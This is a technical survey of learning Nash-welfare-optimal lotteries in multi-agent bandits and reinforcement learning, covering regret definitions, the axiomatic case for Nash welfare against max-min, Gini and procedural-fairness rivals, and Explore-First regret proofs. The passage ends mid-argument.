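# Learning Nash-welfare-optimal policies in multi-agent bandits and reinforcement learning

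## The setting, the Nash welfare objective and regret

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. In every round, a decision-maker picks one of a fixed set of options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward whose average she does not know, and she sees only the reward of the arm she picks. Trying an unfamiliar arm may reduce her immediate reward, but it provides information she can use later. Bandit theory is largely about how to balance immediate reward and information.

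In the textbook bandit model, one person collects all the rewards, but many decisions affect several people at once. For example, a company sets one rule for all its employees, and a conference picks one reviewing procedure for research communities that want different things. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2020) introduced a bandit problem for such cases and proposed maximizing Nash social welfare, the product of everyone's expected rewards. The idea goes back to John Nash's work in 1950, and economists have since derived it from axioms about fair collective choice.

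The problem has $N$ agents, $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. An agent is anyone who receives a reward from each pull, such as a person, a group or a stakeholder. In each round, a single learner chooses one arm for all the agents. Arm $j$ gives agent $i$ a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu_{i,j}$. The learner would need to know only these $N \times K$ means, but it starts out knowing none of them.

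In round $t$ the learner chooses a policy $\pi_t$, a probability distribution over the arms, and draws one arm from it. Under bandit feedback, the learner then sees every agent's reward for that arm only. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) also studies full-information feedback, where the learner sees every agent's reward for every arm after each round. The paper distinguishes stochastic environments, in which the table of means stays fixed, from adversarial ones, in which the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round.

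Under a policy $\pi$, agent $i$ expects

$$u_i(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, \mu_{i,j}.$$

Every welfare function below takes these $N$ numbers and turns them into one.

### Why the target is a lottery

In a single-agent bandit, the learner tries to find the best arm, but when there are several agents, the best arm may differ from one agent to another. The obvious solution is to add up the agents' mean rewards for each arm and look for the arm with the highest total, which reduces the problem to an ordinary bandit.

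Hossain and colleagues use an example with ten agents and two arms to show what goes wrong. Four agents get a reward of 1 from arm 1 and 0 from arm 2, and the other six get the reverse. If $x$ is the probability of pulling arm 1, each of the four has an expected reward of $x$ and each of the six has an expected reward of $1-x$.

The sum of expected rewards is $4x + 6(1-x) = 6 - 2x$, which is largest at $x = 0$. A learner that maximizes the sum will end up always pulling arm 2, which gives four people nothing. The minimum expected reward is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is largest at $x = 0.5$. The product of expected rewards is $x^4(1-x)^6$. Its logarithm is $4\log x + 6\log(1-x)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $4/x = 6/(1-x)$, so the product is largest at $x = 0.4$.

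| What the learner maximizes | Chance of arm 1 | Each of the four expects | Each of the six expects | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | about 0.51 |

Maximizing the product gives each camp a share of the pulls equal to its share of the population. Whether that is fairer than a 50/50 lottery is debatable. The 50/50 lottery gives a camp of four the same share of the pulls as a camp of six, and would also treat a camp of one and a camp of nine equally. The 40/60 lottery lowers the total from 6 to 5.2. The drop is proportionally smaller when the camps are close in size, a case that Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) use to make the same point in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*. With 51 agents against 49, always pulling the majority's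 arm yields a total of 51, and the proportional lottery yields 50.02.

The optimal $x$ in the example depends heavily on the four agents getting nothing from arm 2. If they got 0.2 from it instead, the $x$ that maximizes the product would drop from 0.4 to 0.25. If they got 0.4, it would drop to 0, and maximizing Nash welfare would mean always pulling arm 2, as maximizing the sum does. So the optimum can be a single arm, but the learner has to search over lotteries because it cannot know in advance whether a single arm is optimal.

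The lottery is fair in expectation, but in any single round of the original example some agent gets nothing, so the product of the rewards received is always zero. The 0.4 and 0.6 are expectations that become shares of the pulls over many rounds, which is the natural reading when the same agents stay for all $T$ rounds. For a one-time decision, the lottery offers only equal or proportional chances.

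### The welfare functions

Product Nash welfare is $\prod_i u_i$, and geometric-mean Nash welfare is its $N$-th root, $\left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/N}$. Both rank vectors of expected rewards in the same order, so the same policy maximizes both in a stochastic bandit. Both require non-negative rewards, since the product of two negative rewards is positive.

The product looks awkward to maximize over all lotteries, but its logarithm is easy:

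$$\log \prod_{i=1}^{N} u_i(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, \mu_{i,j}\Big).$$

Each $u_i$ is linear in $\pi$ and the logarithm is concave, so the sum of the $\log u_i$ is concave in $\pi$. Every local maximum over the set of lotteries is therefore global, and standard convex optimization finds the best lottery in polynomial time given the table of means or an estimate of it. Because the logarithm is increasing, this lottery also maximizes the product of the $u_i$.

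Calculus also gives a test for the optimum. For every arm $j$ that the best lottery uses,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_{i,j}}{u_i} = N.$$

In the ten-agent example, arm 1 scores $4 \times 1/0.4 = 10$ and arm 2 scores $6 \times 1/0.6 = 10$. At the margin, the Nash objective is a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with each weight inversely proportional to the agent's current expected reward, so an agent who expects almost nothing gets a very large weight.

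As an objective, Nash welfare lies between the sum and the minimum of the agents' rewards. Jones and colleagues write the relation as $(\min_i u_i)^N \le \prod_i u_i \le \big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i\big)^N$. Taking $N$-th roots shows that the geometric mean lies between the worst-off agent's reward and the average.

Two other families of welfare functions also lie between the average and the minimum. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) compares Nash welfare with minimum welfare and with one of these families, generalized Gini welfare. This is a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, sorted from worst-off to best-off, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_N \ge 0$ that add up to 1. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on $w_1$ gives the minimum. In the ten-agent example, the Gini optimum depends only on the total weight of the four worst-off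 places. The best $x$ is 0 if that total is below one half and 0.5 if it is above. If it is exactly one half, every $x$ from 0 to 0.5 ties. No choice of weights makes 0.4 the unique optimum, because the Gini function is piecewise linear and a unique maximum must be at a corner.

The $p$-mean family moves smoothly instead:

$$M_p(u) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ tends to 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ tends to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. In the example, the best $x$ is about 0.31 at $p = 0.5$, 0.4 at $p = 0$ and about 0.45 at $p = -1$. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) uses this family to measure fairness across rounds, but the formula works equally well across agents. Nash welfare is the case $p = 0$, so choosing it requires a reason to prefer that value, and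 the usual reason is the axioms.

### Regret and the difference of scale

A learner that starts out ignorant will use bad policies for a while. Regret adds up what this costs. For a welfare function $F$ in a stochastic bandit,

$$R_T = T \cdot \max_{\pi} F(\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} F(\pi_t),$$

where $F(\pi)$ is the welfare computed from the true means. The yardstick is the best fixed lottery, and the learner gets credit for the lottery it used in each round, not for the arm that happened to come up. In an adversarial environment the yardstick is the fixed lottery with the highest total welfare in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round goes to zero, and the learner does as well as the best lottery in the long run.

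Suppose two learners face the ten-agent example for 10,000 rounds. One always plays 50/50 and the other always pulls arm 2. Under the geometric mean, the first has a regret of about 102 and the second about 5,102. Under the product, the same two policies have regrets of about 2 and 12.

The product shrinks very fast as the number of agents grows. If 80 agents each expect 0.9, their geometric mean is 0.9, but their product is $0.9^{80}$, or about 0.0002. If 0.9 each is the best that any lottery can achieve, no learner can have a product regret above about 2.2 in 10,000 rounds, even one that leaves some agent with nothing in every round. An upper bound of 100 on product regret would be true here but uninformative. Product-regret bounds therefore need to be read alongside $N$ and the attainable welfare.

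Zhang and colleagues call the product "an unnatural learning objective" because multiplying everyone's reward by a factor $c$ multiplies the product by $c^N$, but the geometric mean only by $c$. They add that the two versions can have different optimal policies when rewards vary from round to round, because the lottery that maximizes a sum of products may not maximize the sum of geometric means. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) still uses the product to define regret.

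The geometric mean has a more sensible scale than the product, but it is harder to learn because it can change sharply when an agent's expected reward is near zero. If 79 agents each have an expected reward of 1 and one more has an expected reward of a millionth, the geometric mean is about 0.84. If that last agent's expected reward is 0 instead, the geometric mean is 0. A learner that has seen this agent receive nothing in a hundred pulls cannot tell the two cases apart, even though their welfare differs by 0.84. In contrast, when one agent's expected reward changes by some amount, the product changes by at most that amount. The first learning algorithms for this problem rely on this fact.

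Nash regret is another quantity with a confusingly similar name. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) studies it for a setting in which each round serves a different person. It uses the geometric mean over the $T$ rounds, not over $N$ agents who share every pull. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) writes it as $\mu^\star - \big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\mu_{I_t}\big)^{1/T}$, where $\mu^\star$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $I_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$.

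### From bandits to Markov decision processes

In a bandit, pulling an arm doesn't affect the rewards of later pulls. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action's rewards depend on the current state, and the action also influences the next state. Vaccine distribution, one of Mandal and Gan's motivating examples, fits an MDP because whom you vaccinate this week changes who is at risk next week. In their version, an episode lasts $H$ steps, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step, and each agent $i$ has a separate reward function $r_i$. The value of a policy $\pi$ to agent $i$, written $V_i(\pi)$, is the agent's expected total reward over the episode. Nash welfare is the product (or geometric mean) of the agents' values. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

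The value is a complicated function of the policy, since early choices change the odds of everything that follows. It becomes simple after a change of variables. The occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. In these terms

$$V_i = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_i(s,a),$$

which is linear, just as $u_i$ was linear in the lottery. The occupancy measures that some policy can produce form a convex set, and from any of them one can read the policy back off by dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total probability of being in $s$ at step $h$. So when the transition probabilities and rewards are known, the logarithm trick works again, with $q$ in place of $\pi$.

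### Neighbouring problems

Several literatures use similar terms for different problems. In some multi-agent bandits, each agent gets its own arm or share of the arms, and the problem is to decide who gets which. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) also maximizes a Nash product, but over a separate allocation for each agent. The agents in the example conflict only because they must all share one pull. With separate allocations, the four could get arm 1 and the other six arm 2 without conflict.

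Other work studies fairness towards the arms. Hossain and colleagues cite rules that a learner must never favour a worse arm over a better one, that arms of similar quality should get similar chances, and that each arm must get some minimum share of the pulls. Such rules make sense when the arms are people, such as job applicants, but when the arms are policy options, nobody is wronged if one is never chosen.

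Nash welfare is also distinct from Nash equilibrium, though both are named after John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and it can be bad for everyone. In this setting, the agents have no strategies. Mandal and Gan sketch an extension in which each agent has its own action, but a central planner still computes the joint policy, and the objective does not account for the agents' incentives to deviate from it.

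## Axiomatic arguments for Nash welfare and for its rivals

People usually argue for Nash welfare by listing conditions that any fair ranking of policies should meet and proving that only ranking by Nash welfare meets them all.

John Nash gave the first proof of this kind in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can agree on any of several deals, and each has a fallback if talks fail. Nash required that no other deal make both people better off, that the chosen deal treat two bargainers in identical positions alike, that it not depend on the scale used for either person's utility, and that it stay the same if deals they did not choose are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks.

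In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea from a two-person bargain to a ranking of outcomes for a whole society. They measured welfare from an "origin", a state about as bad as possible for everyone, because a society has no talks whose failure could set the baseline. Mandal and Gan applied Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms to policies in an MDP, with zero total reward as the origin.

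### Four axioms and one ranking

Suppose a function $W$ gives each policy a score, which may depend on the agents' reward functions. Mandal and Gan put four conditions on it:

- Pareto optimality: if one policy gives every agent at least as much as another policy, and gives some agent more, it has a strictly higher score.
- Anonymity: exchanging the agents' reward functions among them leaves every score unchanged.
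- Continuity: if policy 2 scores between policies 1 and 3, some mixture of 1 and 3 has the same score as policy 2. The mixture blends occupancy measures, not action probabilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the $N$ ratios $V_i(\pi_1)/V_i(\pi_2)$. Any other pair of policies with the same ratios ranks the same way, even under different reward functions.

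The last condition, which we call the ratio axiom, matters most. It implies that doubling an agent's value counts the same whether she goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. It also makes each agent's units irrelevant, since a constant that multiplies all of her rewards cancels out of the ratio.

With two agents, the product follows from these conditions in a few steps. Suppose policy A gives the agents values of 0.2 and 0.6, and policy B gives them 0.4 and 0.3. Going from A to B doubles agent 1's value and halves agent 2's. Going from policy C, with values 0.2 and 0.4, to policy D, with 0.4 and 0.2, does the same, so by the ratio axiom A and B must rank the same way as C and D. Going from C to D also just swaps the two agents' values, so C and D tie by anonymity, and therefore A and B tie too. The same argument works for any two policies with equal products (here 0.12). If the products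 differ, Pareto optimality determines which policy is better.

Mandal and Gan prove that, for any number of agents, if every state has at least four actions and $W$ satisfies all four axioms, then $W$ is an increasing function of Nash welfare. The product, its logarithm and the geometric mean are all such functions.

Their proof first turns $W$ into a ranking of lists of positive numbers. To compare lists $x$ and $y$, they construct rewards so that one action always gives each agent $i$ the reward $x_i$ and another always gives her $y_i$, then check which action $W$ scores higher. The ratio axiom ensures that the rest of the construction does not affect the comparison. Two further actions give all agents the same reward, one a high amount and the other a low amount. By continuity, some mixture of these two is exactly as good as $x$, and the equal reward in that mixture is the score $F(x)$.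 Scoring $x$ and $y$ together takes four actions, which is the reason for the condition in the theorem. The ratio axiom also implies that multiplying each agent's entries in both lists by her own positive constant does not change the order of $F(x)$ and $F(y)$. A 1976 theorem by Dale Osborne then implies that $F$ is an increasing function of $\prod_i x_i^{c_i}$ for some exponents $c_i$, and anonymity makes the exponents equal.

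The proof deals only with strictly positive values. Mandal and Gan write that the product satisfies Pareto optimality because it increases with each agent's value, but this fails when some agent gets nothing. A policy with values 0 and 0.9 has the same product as one with values 0 and 0.1, although it is better for one agent and no worse for the other.

When all values are positive, anyone who rejects Nash welfare must reject at least one of the theorem's axioms, and the ratio axiom is the obvious candidate.

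### What happens when one agent's units change

Mandal and Gan use a small example to show how other objectives break the ratio axiom. In a one-step version, agent 1 gets 1 dollar from arm $a$ and nothing from arm $b$, and agent 2 gets 0.25 dollars from arm $a$ and 0.75 from arm $b$. The choice is between a 50/50 lottery and a 75/25 lottery that favours arm $a$. Recording agent 2's rewards in quarters instead of dollars multiplies her numbers by four and changes nothing else.

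| Objective | 50/50, dollars | 75/25, dollars | 50/50, quarters for agent 2 | 75/25, quarters for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.281 | 1 | 1.125 |

The sum, the minimum and the Gini function all reverse their ranking of the two lotteries. The product ranks 75/25 higher in both cases, and 75/25 has the highest product of all lotteries over these two arms. Other Gini weights do not prevent a reversal. If the better-off agent's weight is above one third, the Gini ranking reverses in the other direction. For a weight of exactly one third, Mandal and Gan give a second example with different rewards.

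The minimum also violates Pareto optimality. If agent 1 gets 1 from either of two arms, and agent 2 gets 1 from the first and 2 from the second, both arms have a minimum of 1, though the second is better. Breaking ties by the next-worst-off agent would fix this, but not the dependence on units. The Gini function satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity and continuity as long as its weights are positive and strictly decreasing, so only the ratio axiom, of the four, distinguishes it from Nash welfare.

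### What the optimum guarantees to individuals and groups

Besides the axioms, Nash welfare has some consequences that people who care nothing for ratios might want. They follow from one inequality. Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy with the highest Nash welfare, and suppose that it gives every agent something. Move its occupancy measure a tiny step towards that of any other policy $\pi$. The logarithm of Nash welfare then changes at the rate $\sum_i \big(V_i(\pi) - V_i(\pi^\star)\big)/V_i(\pi^\star)$. At a maximum this rate cannot be positive, so

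$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{V_i(\pi)}{V_i(\pi^\star)} \le N \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

None of the terms is negative, so none can exceed $N$. Mandal and Gan conclude that every agent gets at least $1/N$ of what she would get under the max-min policy, which maximizes the minimum value. But the inequality holds for every policy $\pi$, so each agent also gets at least $1/N$ of what she would get if she could choose the policy herself, which is a stronger guarantee than the one they state.

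Mandal and Gan also prove that the bound against max-min is tight. With ten agents, their construction has one arm that gives nine agents a reward of 1 and the tenth almost nothing, and another that gives everyone 0.01. The max-min policy always pulls the second arm, while the Nash-optimal policy pulls the first about 90% of the time. Compared with max-min, the Nash-optimal policy raises the reward of each of the nine agents from 0.01 to about 0.9 but lowers the tenth agent's from 0.01 to about 0.001.

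Groups have a guarantee too. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, contains the lotteries that no group could improve on with its proportional share of the pulls. A group $A$ with $|A|$ members has a share of $|A|/N$. It blocks a lottery $\pi$ if some lottery $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\frac{|A|}{N}\, u_i(\pi') \ge u_i(\pi) \quad \text{for all } i \in A,$$

with strict inequality for at least one member. The core is the set of lotteries that no group blocks. The comparison is hypothetical, since no group controls any pulls, and it assumes that the group gets nothing from the pulls outside its share.

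The Nash-optimal lottery is in the core. If a group $A$ blocked it with a lottery $\pi'$, the ratio $u_i(\pi')/u_i(\pi^\star)$ would be at least $N/|A|$ for each of the $|A|$ members and larger for one of them. These ratios would then add up to more than $N$, which contradicts the inequality above. Hossain and colleagues call this a folklore result and refer readers to Fain and colleagues for the derivation.

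In the earlier example with camps of four and six, the core contains only the 40/60 lottery. If the smaller camp's arm got less than 40% of the pulls, that camp would do better by taking its 40% share and using it on its own arm. If that arm got more than 40%, the larger camp would do better with its own 60% share. The core therefore excludes the 50/50 lottery that max-min recommends, so it is a strong argument for Nash welfare only for those who want larger groups to have more influence.

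These guarantees hold for the exact optimum. Hossain and colleagues point out that a learner with low regret in Nash welfare may not come similarly close to meeting them, and they leave open whether it does.

### Where zero lies

The ratio axiom removes the dependence on units, but ratios still depend on where zero is set. Adding 0.25 to both of an agent's values changes their ratio, although multiplying both by four does not.

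The dollars example shows how much can depend on this. Agent 2 gets at least 0.25 whichever arm comes up, and arm $b$ gives her 0.5 on top. Call the sure amount $c$ and let $x$ be the probability of arm $a$. The product is then

$$x \,\big(c + 0.5\,(1-x)\big),$$

which is largest at $x = c + 0.5$, or at $x = 1$ if $c$ is above 0.5. With $c = 0.25$, the best lottery is 75/25. If the designer leaves the sure quarter out of the accounts, $c$ is 0 and the best lottery is 50/50. If she includes another 0.25 that agent 2 receives from elsewhere, the learner should always pull arm $a$. In all three cases, arm $b$ is worth exactly half a dollar more to agent 2 than arm $a$.

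The sum has the opposite weakness. It depends on every agent's units but not on anyone's zero point, since adding a constant to one agent's rewards raises the total of every policy equally.

The shift from 50/50 to 75/25 in agent 1's favor is reasonable if the numbers measure how well off the two agents are, because agent 2 then starts out better off. If the zero is just where a rating scale happened to start, the shift is arbitrary. The shift also gives agents a reason to claim that their fallback is worth nothing.

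Nash's own solution avoids the arbitrariness because it multiplies gains. It maximizes $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$, where $d_i$ is what agent $i$ gets if the talks fail. The list of these amounts is called the disagreement point. Shifting the zero of an agent's utility scale changes $u_i$ and $d_i$ by the same amount, so the gain stays the same. The bandit objective sets every $d_i$ to 0. In the example, $d_2$ depends on whether agent 2 keeps her quarter dollar if nobody pulls any arm. If she keeps it, $d_2 = 0.25$ and the answer is 50/50, but if she loses it, $d_2 = 0$ and the answer is 75/25.

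A designer could set $d_i$ to each agent's value under some default policy, and the logarithm trick still works as long as everyone gains. But the default then influences the result, because an agent who does well under it has a high $d_i$, and subtracting that shifts the lottery towards her, as it does for agent 2.

Measuring rewards from each agent's worst arm makes the zero point depend on which arms are available, although it looks more neutral. In the example, this method gives 50/50. Adding a third arm that gives both agents nothing lowers agent 2's worst reward from 0.25 to 0 and moves the best lottery over the other two arms to 75/25, even though no sensible policy would ever pull the new arm. Independence of irrelevant alternatives should exclude this kind of influence.

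So the axioms justify the Nash product only after someone has chosen a zero point for each agent's reward, and they don't determine that choice. The core and the $1/N$ guarantee have the same limitation, because both compare fractions of an agent's reward.

### The case for max-min and Gini welfare

Supporters of max-min can point to the agent who dropped from 0.01 to 0.001. If 0.01 is the least she can live on, a ninetyfold gain for nine other people doesn't obviously make up for her loss. Mandal and Gan themselves mention bandit systems for maternal and child healthcare, where they say researchers found that maximizing the minimum gave better fairness guarantees.

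The same example also supports an objection to max-min, which holds nine agents at 0.01, when they could have 0.9, to spare the tenth a loss of 0.009. It would do the same to nine million agents. Hossain and colleagues report a common view of max-min as "too extreme" for this kind of reason. Which side is more convincing depends on whether losing 0.009 would be fatal or negligible for the tenth agent, and the ratio axiom prevents the objective from using that information. An agent for whom the decision is trivial has as much influence on the Nash optimum as one for whom it is vital, if their rewards have the same proportions.

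That is also the best argument for generalized Gini welfare. Its ranking can reverse when one agent's rewards are converted from dollars to quarters, but this is a flaw only if the conversion rate is unknown. If all rewards are in the same currency, or in years of healthy life, any change of units applies to everyone and leaves the Gini ranking unchanged. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards also preserves the Gini ranking but can change the Nash ranking. In the example of the two camps, adding 0.5 to every reward lowers the Nash-optimal probability of the smaller camp's arm from 0.4 to 0.3, while the Gini and max-min optima do not change.

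A defender of Nash welfare can accept that drop. Once everyone has a decent amount regardless of the decision, losing a vote takes away a smaller share of what an agent has, so the total can count for more. She can add that someone has to choose the Gini weights. But her strongest argument, that nobody can compare units across agents, doesn't apply where people can compare them.

### Guarantees that the designer sets

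Sometimes a designer wants to guarantee specific amounts of reward to particular agents. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) let the designer choose a number $C_i$ between 0 and 1 for each agent $i$. A policy is fair if each agent's expected reward is at least $C_i$ times what her favourite arm would give her. The goal is to find the fair policy with the largest sum of rewards.

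They object that Nash welfare's guarantees are implicit and that a designer cannot set them. Suppose two agents prefer opposite arms, each receiving a reward of 1 from its preferred arm and 0 from the other, and the designer has promised the first agent an expected reward of one third and the second two thirds. Maximizing the product of their expected rewards gives each agent one half, so the second agent gets less than it was promised.

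Weights would fix this. If one maximizes $\prod_i u_i^{w_i}$ with weights that add up to 1, the argument behind the $1/N$ guarantee shows that agent $i$ gets at least the fraction $w_i$ of her maximum. Weights of one third and two thirds produce the lottery that the designer promised. In general, maximizing a weighted product can guarantee any set of promised fractions that add up to at most 1, but it gives up anonymity. This covers one of the two conditions under which Manupriya and colleagues prove that a fair policy exists.

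Under their other condition, each $C_i$ is at most 1 divided by the smaller of the number of agents and the number of arms. This allows guarantees that maximizing Nash welfare can violate. With two arms, a designer can guarantee every agent half of her maximum, however many agents there are, by pulling both arms equally often. The 40/60 lottery gives the smaller camp less than half.

A low promise, on the other hand, can leave a minority with very little. If everyone in the two camps has a promise of 0.1, the fair policy with the largest sum pulls the smaller camp's arm 10% of the time. The four agents in that camp get 0.1 each, whereas Nash welfare gives them 0.4 each. Promises defined as percentages of a maximum also depend on where zero utility is set. In the dollars example, agent 2's guaranteed 0.25 is already a third of her maximum of 0.75, so a promise of one third entitles her to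 no pulls of arm $b$.

Manupriya and colleagues also write their objective as a Nash product, in which each agent contributes the exponential of her reward. The connection to Nash welfare is only formal, because the product of these exponentials is the exponential of the sum of the rewards.

### An equal say instead of fair rewards

All of these objectives judge a policy by the rewards it produces. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that people also want a say in the decision. They retell a story from the psychologists Lind and Tyler about a woman in traffic court. The judge dismissed her case, but she left angry because he had never listened to her evidence.

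Their definition gives each of the $N$ agents $1/N$ of the probability, all of which must go to her favourite arm or arms. An agent's decision share is the total probability of her favourite arms. If every agent has a single favourite, the lottery is the same as drawing an agent at random and letting her choose. To handle ties, Caiata and colleagues maximize the Nash product with decision shares in place of utilities, and they prove that the result is procedurally fair and lies in a core defined by decision shares.

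Maximising the two products can give very different lotteries. In one example from Caiata and colleagues, agent 1 gets 1 from arm 1 and 0.99 from arm 2, while agent 2 gets 0 from arm 1 and 1 from arm 2. The ordinary Nash optimum always pulls arm 2, never agent 1's favourite. A procedurally fair policy pulls each arm half the time, which raises agent 1's expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts agent 2's from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses as a result of valuing representation for its own sake, and call the inefficiency "not a defect".

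Much of this conflict again depends on where zero is set. If we measure each agent's reward relative to her worse arm, agent 1 gets 0.01 or 0, agent 2 gets 0 or 1, and the ordinary Nash optimum is 50/50 as well. With only two arms, the two criteria always agree when rewards are measured this way. The main technical advantage of decision shares over Nash welfare is that they require only knowing each agent's favorite arm, without units or a zero point for rewards.

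Decision shares ignore everything about the agents' preferences except which arms are their favourites. If arm 2 gave agent 1 a reward of 1 instead of 0.99, both arms would be her favourites, and the policy that maximises the product of decision shares would change from 50/50 to always pulling arm 2. It is also doubtful whether a decision share amounts to a say. The woman in the story wanted the judge to hear her, but agents don't tell the learner anything when it infers their favourite arms from reward data.

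The most damaging counterexample to procedural fairness is one where a compromise is available. Suppose that each of two agents gets a reward of 1 from her own favourite arm and 0 from the other's, and that a third arm gives both of them 0.9. A policy that maximizes Nash welfare always pulls the third arm. A procedurally fair policy never does, because the arm is nobody's favourite, and both agents get 0.5 on average. Caiata and colleagues rule out such compromises deliberately by counting an agent's share only towards her top choice, as in an election with a single non-transferable vote. But both agents here would give up their equal say to get the third arm.

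## Proofs that Nash welfare can be learned in stochastic bandits

Finding the best lottery is routine convex optimization when the true means $\mu_{i,j}$ are known. A learner must estimate them from noisy rewards, and to improve its estimates it must keep pulling arms that may be bad for everyone. Hossain and colleagues proved that regret in product Nash welfare can still grow more slowly than $T$ when the reward distributions are fixed. Jones and colleagues later achieved the best possible growth in $T$ with a polynomial-time algorithm.

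Let $F(\pi,\mu) = \prod_i \sum_j \pi_j \mu_{i,j}$ be the welfare of lottery $\pi$ when the table of means is $\mu$. Let $\hat\mu$ be the table of averages observed so far, and $n_j$ the number of times the learner has pulled arm $j$.

### From errors in the means to errors in welfare

The proofs rely on a simple inequality. If $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and $b_1,\dots,b_N$ all lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\Big|\prod_{i=1}^N a_i - \prod_{i=1}^N b_i\Big| \le \sum_{i=1}^N |a_i - b_i|.$$

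To prove it, turn one product into the other by replacing one factor at a time. With three factors,

$$a_1a_2a_3 - b_1b_2b_3 = (a_1-b_1)\,a_2a_3 + b_1(a_2-b_2)\,a_3 + b_1b_2(a_3-b_3).$$

The intermediate products in this telescoping sum cancel. Each difference on the right is multiplied by numbers no larger than 1, so each resulting term has size at most $|a_i-b_i|$. The same steps work for any $N$.

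Now let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be agent $i$'s expected rewards from one lottery under two tables of means. The inequality becomes

$$|F(\pi,\mu) - F(\pi,\hat\mu)| \le \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^K \pi_j\,|\mu_{i,j}-\hat\mu_{i,j}|.$$

If every average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, the estimated welfare of any lottery is therefore off by at most $N\varepsilon$. If the table stays fixed and the lottery changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, welfare changes by at most $N\sum_j|\pi_j-\pi'_j|$. Functions whose rate of change is bounded in this way are called Lipschitz continuous. The geometric mean is not Lipschitz continuous because it changes too sharply near zero, so these proofs do not carry over to it.

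The inequality is often very loose. If 20 agents each have an expected reward of 0.8, an error in one agent's reward is multiplied by $0.8^{19}$, or about 0.014, and the lemma replaces that factor with 1. Jones and colleagues later improved the regret bound by exploiting this slack.

### Explore-First

The simplest of Hossain and colleagues' three algorithms pulls each arm $L$ times, computes the lottery $\hat\pi$ that maximizes $F(\pi,\hat\mu)$, and uses $\hat\pi$ in all remaining rounds.

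Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its mean. Here it implies that, with probability at least $1-2/T^2$, all $NK$ averages are within $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\log(NKT)/L}$ of the truth. If $\pi^\star$ is the best lottery, then

$$F(\pi^\star,\mu) \le F(\pi^\star,\hat\mu) + N\varepsilon \le F(\hat\pi,\hat\mu) + N\varepsilon \le F(\hat\pi,\mu) + 2N\varepsilon.$$

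The first and last steps use the lemma, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best lottery for the estimated table. The learner's regret is therefore at most 1 per round while exploring and at most $2N\varepsilon$ per round afterwards, or about $KL + 2NT\sqrt{\log(NKT)/L}$ in total. A larger $L$ increases the regret from exploration but improves the final lottery. The two terms balance when $L$ is about $(NT/K)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of order $N^{2/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

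This calculation assumes that the errors for all $N$ agents change welfare in the same direction. If the agents' rewards are independent, some errors will cancel. Hossain and colleagues account for this with McDiarmid's inequality, by which a function of many independent inputs stays close to its expected value if no single input can change it much. Here, each input is the set of rewards that one agent gets from one pull of each arm. There are $NL$ inputs, and each can change $F(\pi,\hat\mu)$ by at most $1/L$. For any one lottery, the estimated welfare is then off by about $\sqrt{N/L}$ instead of $N/\sqrt{L}$.

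But McDiarmid's inequality applies to a lottery chosen before seeing the data, while Explore-First chooses one afterwards and tends to choose one whose welfare the data overstate. The bound therefore has to hold for all lotteries at once. Adding up the probabilities that it fails for each lottery would give an infinite sum, because there is a continuum of lotteries rather than finitely many.

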